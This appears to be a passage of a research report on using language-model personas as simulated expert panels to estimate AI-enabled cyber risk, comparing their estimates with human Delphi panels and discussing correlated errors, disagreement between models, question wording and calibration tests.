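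The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' estimates, and were sometimes lower for harder tasks. This was inconsistent with the instructions, which stated that an AI able to solve a harder task could also solve the easier ones. The researchers suggest that the model's estimates may have reflected how relevant each task looked, or that its implied order of difficulty may have been more accurate than their own ranking. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give steadily rising estimates.

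The researchers used the simulated panel alone for the other eight scenarios, although a cybersecurity expert checked its estimates for implausible values. In two of these scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI available in October 2025 would reduce the expected damage. One reason was that the model often replaced a wide, lopsided starting range with a narrow, even one. Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely 2 million dollars, but could be as low as 1 million or as high as 21 million. The researchers' formula for quantities gives an expected damage of (1 + 4 × 2 + 21)/6 = 5 million. If the model keeps the best guess of 2 million but narrows the range to 1 to 3 million, the expected damage falls by 60 per cent, to 2 million.

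### Why personas share errors

A persona changes a model's instructions but not what the model learned in training. If its training texts understate the number of ransomware groups, all five personas will probably guess too low. This is an extreme case of correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging five answers reduces the variance of the error by only 8 per cent. Human experts read many of the same reports, but they have also worked on different incidents.

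Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, measured this by repeating the ransomware study with two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study. The repeat had two rounds, and between them a model acting as facilitator summarised the estimates and arguments.

| Average difference between estimates | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
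| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Feedback made personas of the same model answer almost identically but hardly brought the two models' answers closer together. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of a simulated panel's final answers is a poor guide to uncertainty. They recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

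*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) also suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of persona. On a text-labelling task, different personas of one model agreed with a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90, while different models with the same persona reached only about 0.48 to 0.64. A panel of several models is therefore better than one of several personas of a single model, although models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same public text.

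The personas may also have gained nothing from a second round because they had the same training and background material, and so had no new information to exchange. The human panellists in Sniezek's experiment likewise all had the same information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) tests a possible remedy by giving each copy of a model different evidence before they deliberate. It reports that this improved forecasts, which were scored on 250 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 231 from another collection. In a security panel, a facilitator could give one copy the police statistics and another the insurers' claims data.

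### Agreement with which experts?

SaferAI's earlier work shows why matching a human panel is a weak test. In the pilot study for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop, and seven stayed to the end. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of AI, given a 25 per cent chance without it. The researchers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable.

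The groups settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that real malware development is messier than puzzles, so the AI would help little.

In the published answers to the fourth of the five tasks, three members of group A moved from 40, 55 and 60 per cent before discussion to 55, 60 and 60 after it. Two members of group B moved from 32 and 35 per cent to 33 each. Discussion brought each group closer to agreement, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. On the previous two tasks, the gap had narrowed by a point or two. Five people are too few to prove much, but this is another example of comparable panels reaching different answers.

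On the pilot's first task, the median of the initial answers was the same as the mean after the second round. One expert answered 75 per cent at first and 30 per cent after the discussion. The mean of all seven answers fell from 35 to 28 per cent, but the median was 28 per cent both times.

SaferAI then tested simulated experts in a separate report, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) summarises. The language model's estimates followed the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, rose with the AI's ability, and changed in sensible directions when the researchers varied the attackers' skill and the defences. They also closely matched those of one of two human groups. These tests can reveal incoherent estimates, but estimates that are coherent can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

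When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by an average of 5 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6. So a model can match one panel more closely than a second panel does, but nobody knows which panel was right. SaferAI has not yet checked its risk models against real incidents, and it advises against basing decisions directly on the numbers.

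Models can also disagree with humans because of how a question is worded. In the ransomware study, both of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels gave ransom payments well below the human figures. The briefing stated that 30 per cent of victims pay, and that the ransom paid is 550,000 dollars. Four of the five personas on each model had started from the product of these figures, 165,000 dollars, which is the average over all victims. When the researchers reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of the human median. The same misreading may explain part of the gap that Murray and colleagues found, since 165,000 is 70 per cent below 550,000.

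A simulated panel makes it easy to fix faulty question wording, because a researcher can inspect the model's reasoning and ask again the same day. But if the researcher checks the wording only where the model and the humans disagree, that selection will itself raise their agreement, and questions that both misread in the same way will go unnoticed.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated panels against known results. They hid one AI system's result on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked five personas to estimate it from the other systems' results. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other systems' results was off by 12 to 20. The personas' ranges were less reliable and contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

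These are good results, but predicting a test score from similar scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do. The personas also answered only once, so the test didn't measure whether feedback improves a simulated panel's accuracy.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle with a correct answer, by replacing each person with a copy of a model that began with that person's answer. In the two most closely matched comparisons, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Their consensus did not track accuracy. A facilitator who stops a simulated panel at a consensus threshold would therefore often stop early, with little assurance that the answer is right.

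Test questions can help here, as they do with human experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies weights in the style of Cooke's classical model to a panel of different language models. Equal averaging worked well when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones joined. Weighting by subject gave each model more influence in the subjects where it had proved reliable. Models can answer hundreds of test questions without tiring, which removes one of the method's main burdens. The researcher still has to find questions whose answers were not in the training data.

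Good questions for testing language models on security are hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that public forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A model that predicts elections or sports results well may not be as good at predicting the number of ransomware groups.

### Models beside human experts

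A model may be more useful as a facilitator's assistant than as a panellist. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes combining humans and AI because summarising a large panel's comments is a lot of work for a facilitator and can introduce bias. A model's summary can also be biased, so the panel would need access to the original comments.

Models can also look for facts between rounds. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model research a question independently. A supervising copy then identifies their disagreements and searches for information that could resolve them, such as how often similar events have happened. Dalkey's experiments with added facts suggest that such searches might also help a human panel.

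Models are a poor substitute for discussion between experts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, two experts labelled texts separately and then agreed on final labels. When models simulated the debate starting from the experts' first labels, they reached the agreed label in only 52 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent when they had personas.

The same study uses disagreement between models to decide where experts should spend their time. A security agency could do the same by asking several models 200 questions and sending its panel the 30 on which their answers varied most. It should also send a few questions on which the models agreed, since a mistake that all the models share would not show up as disagreement.
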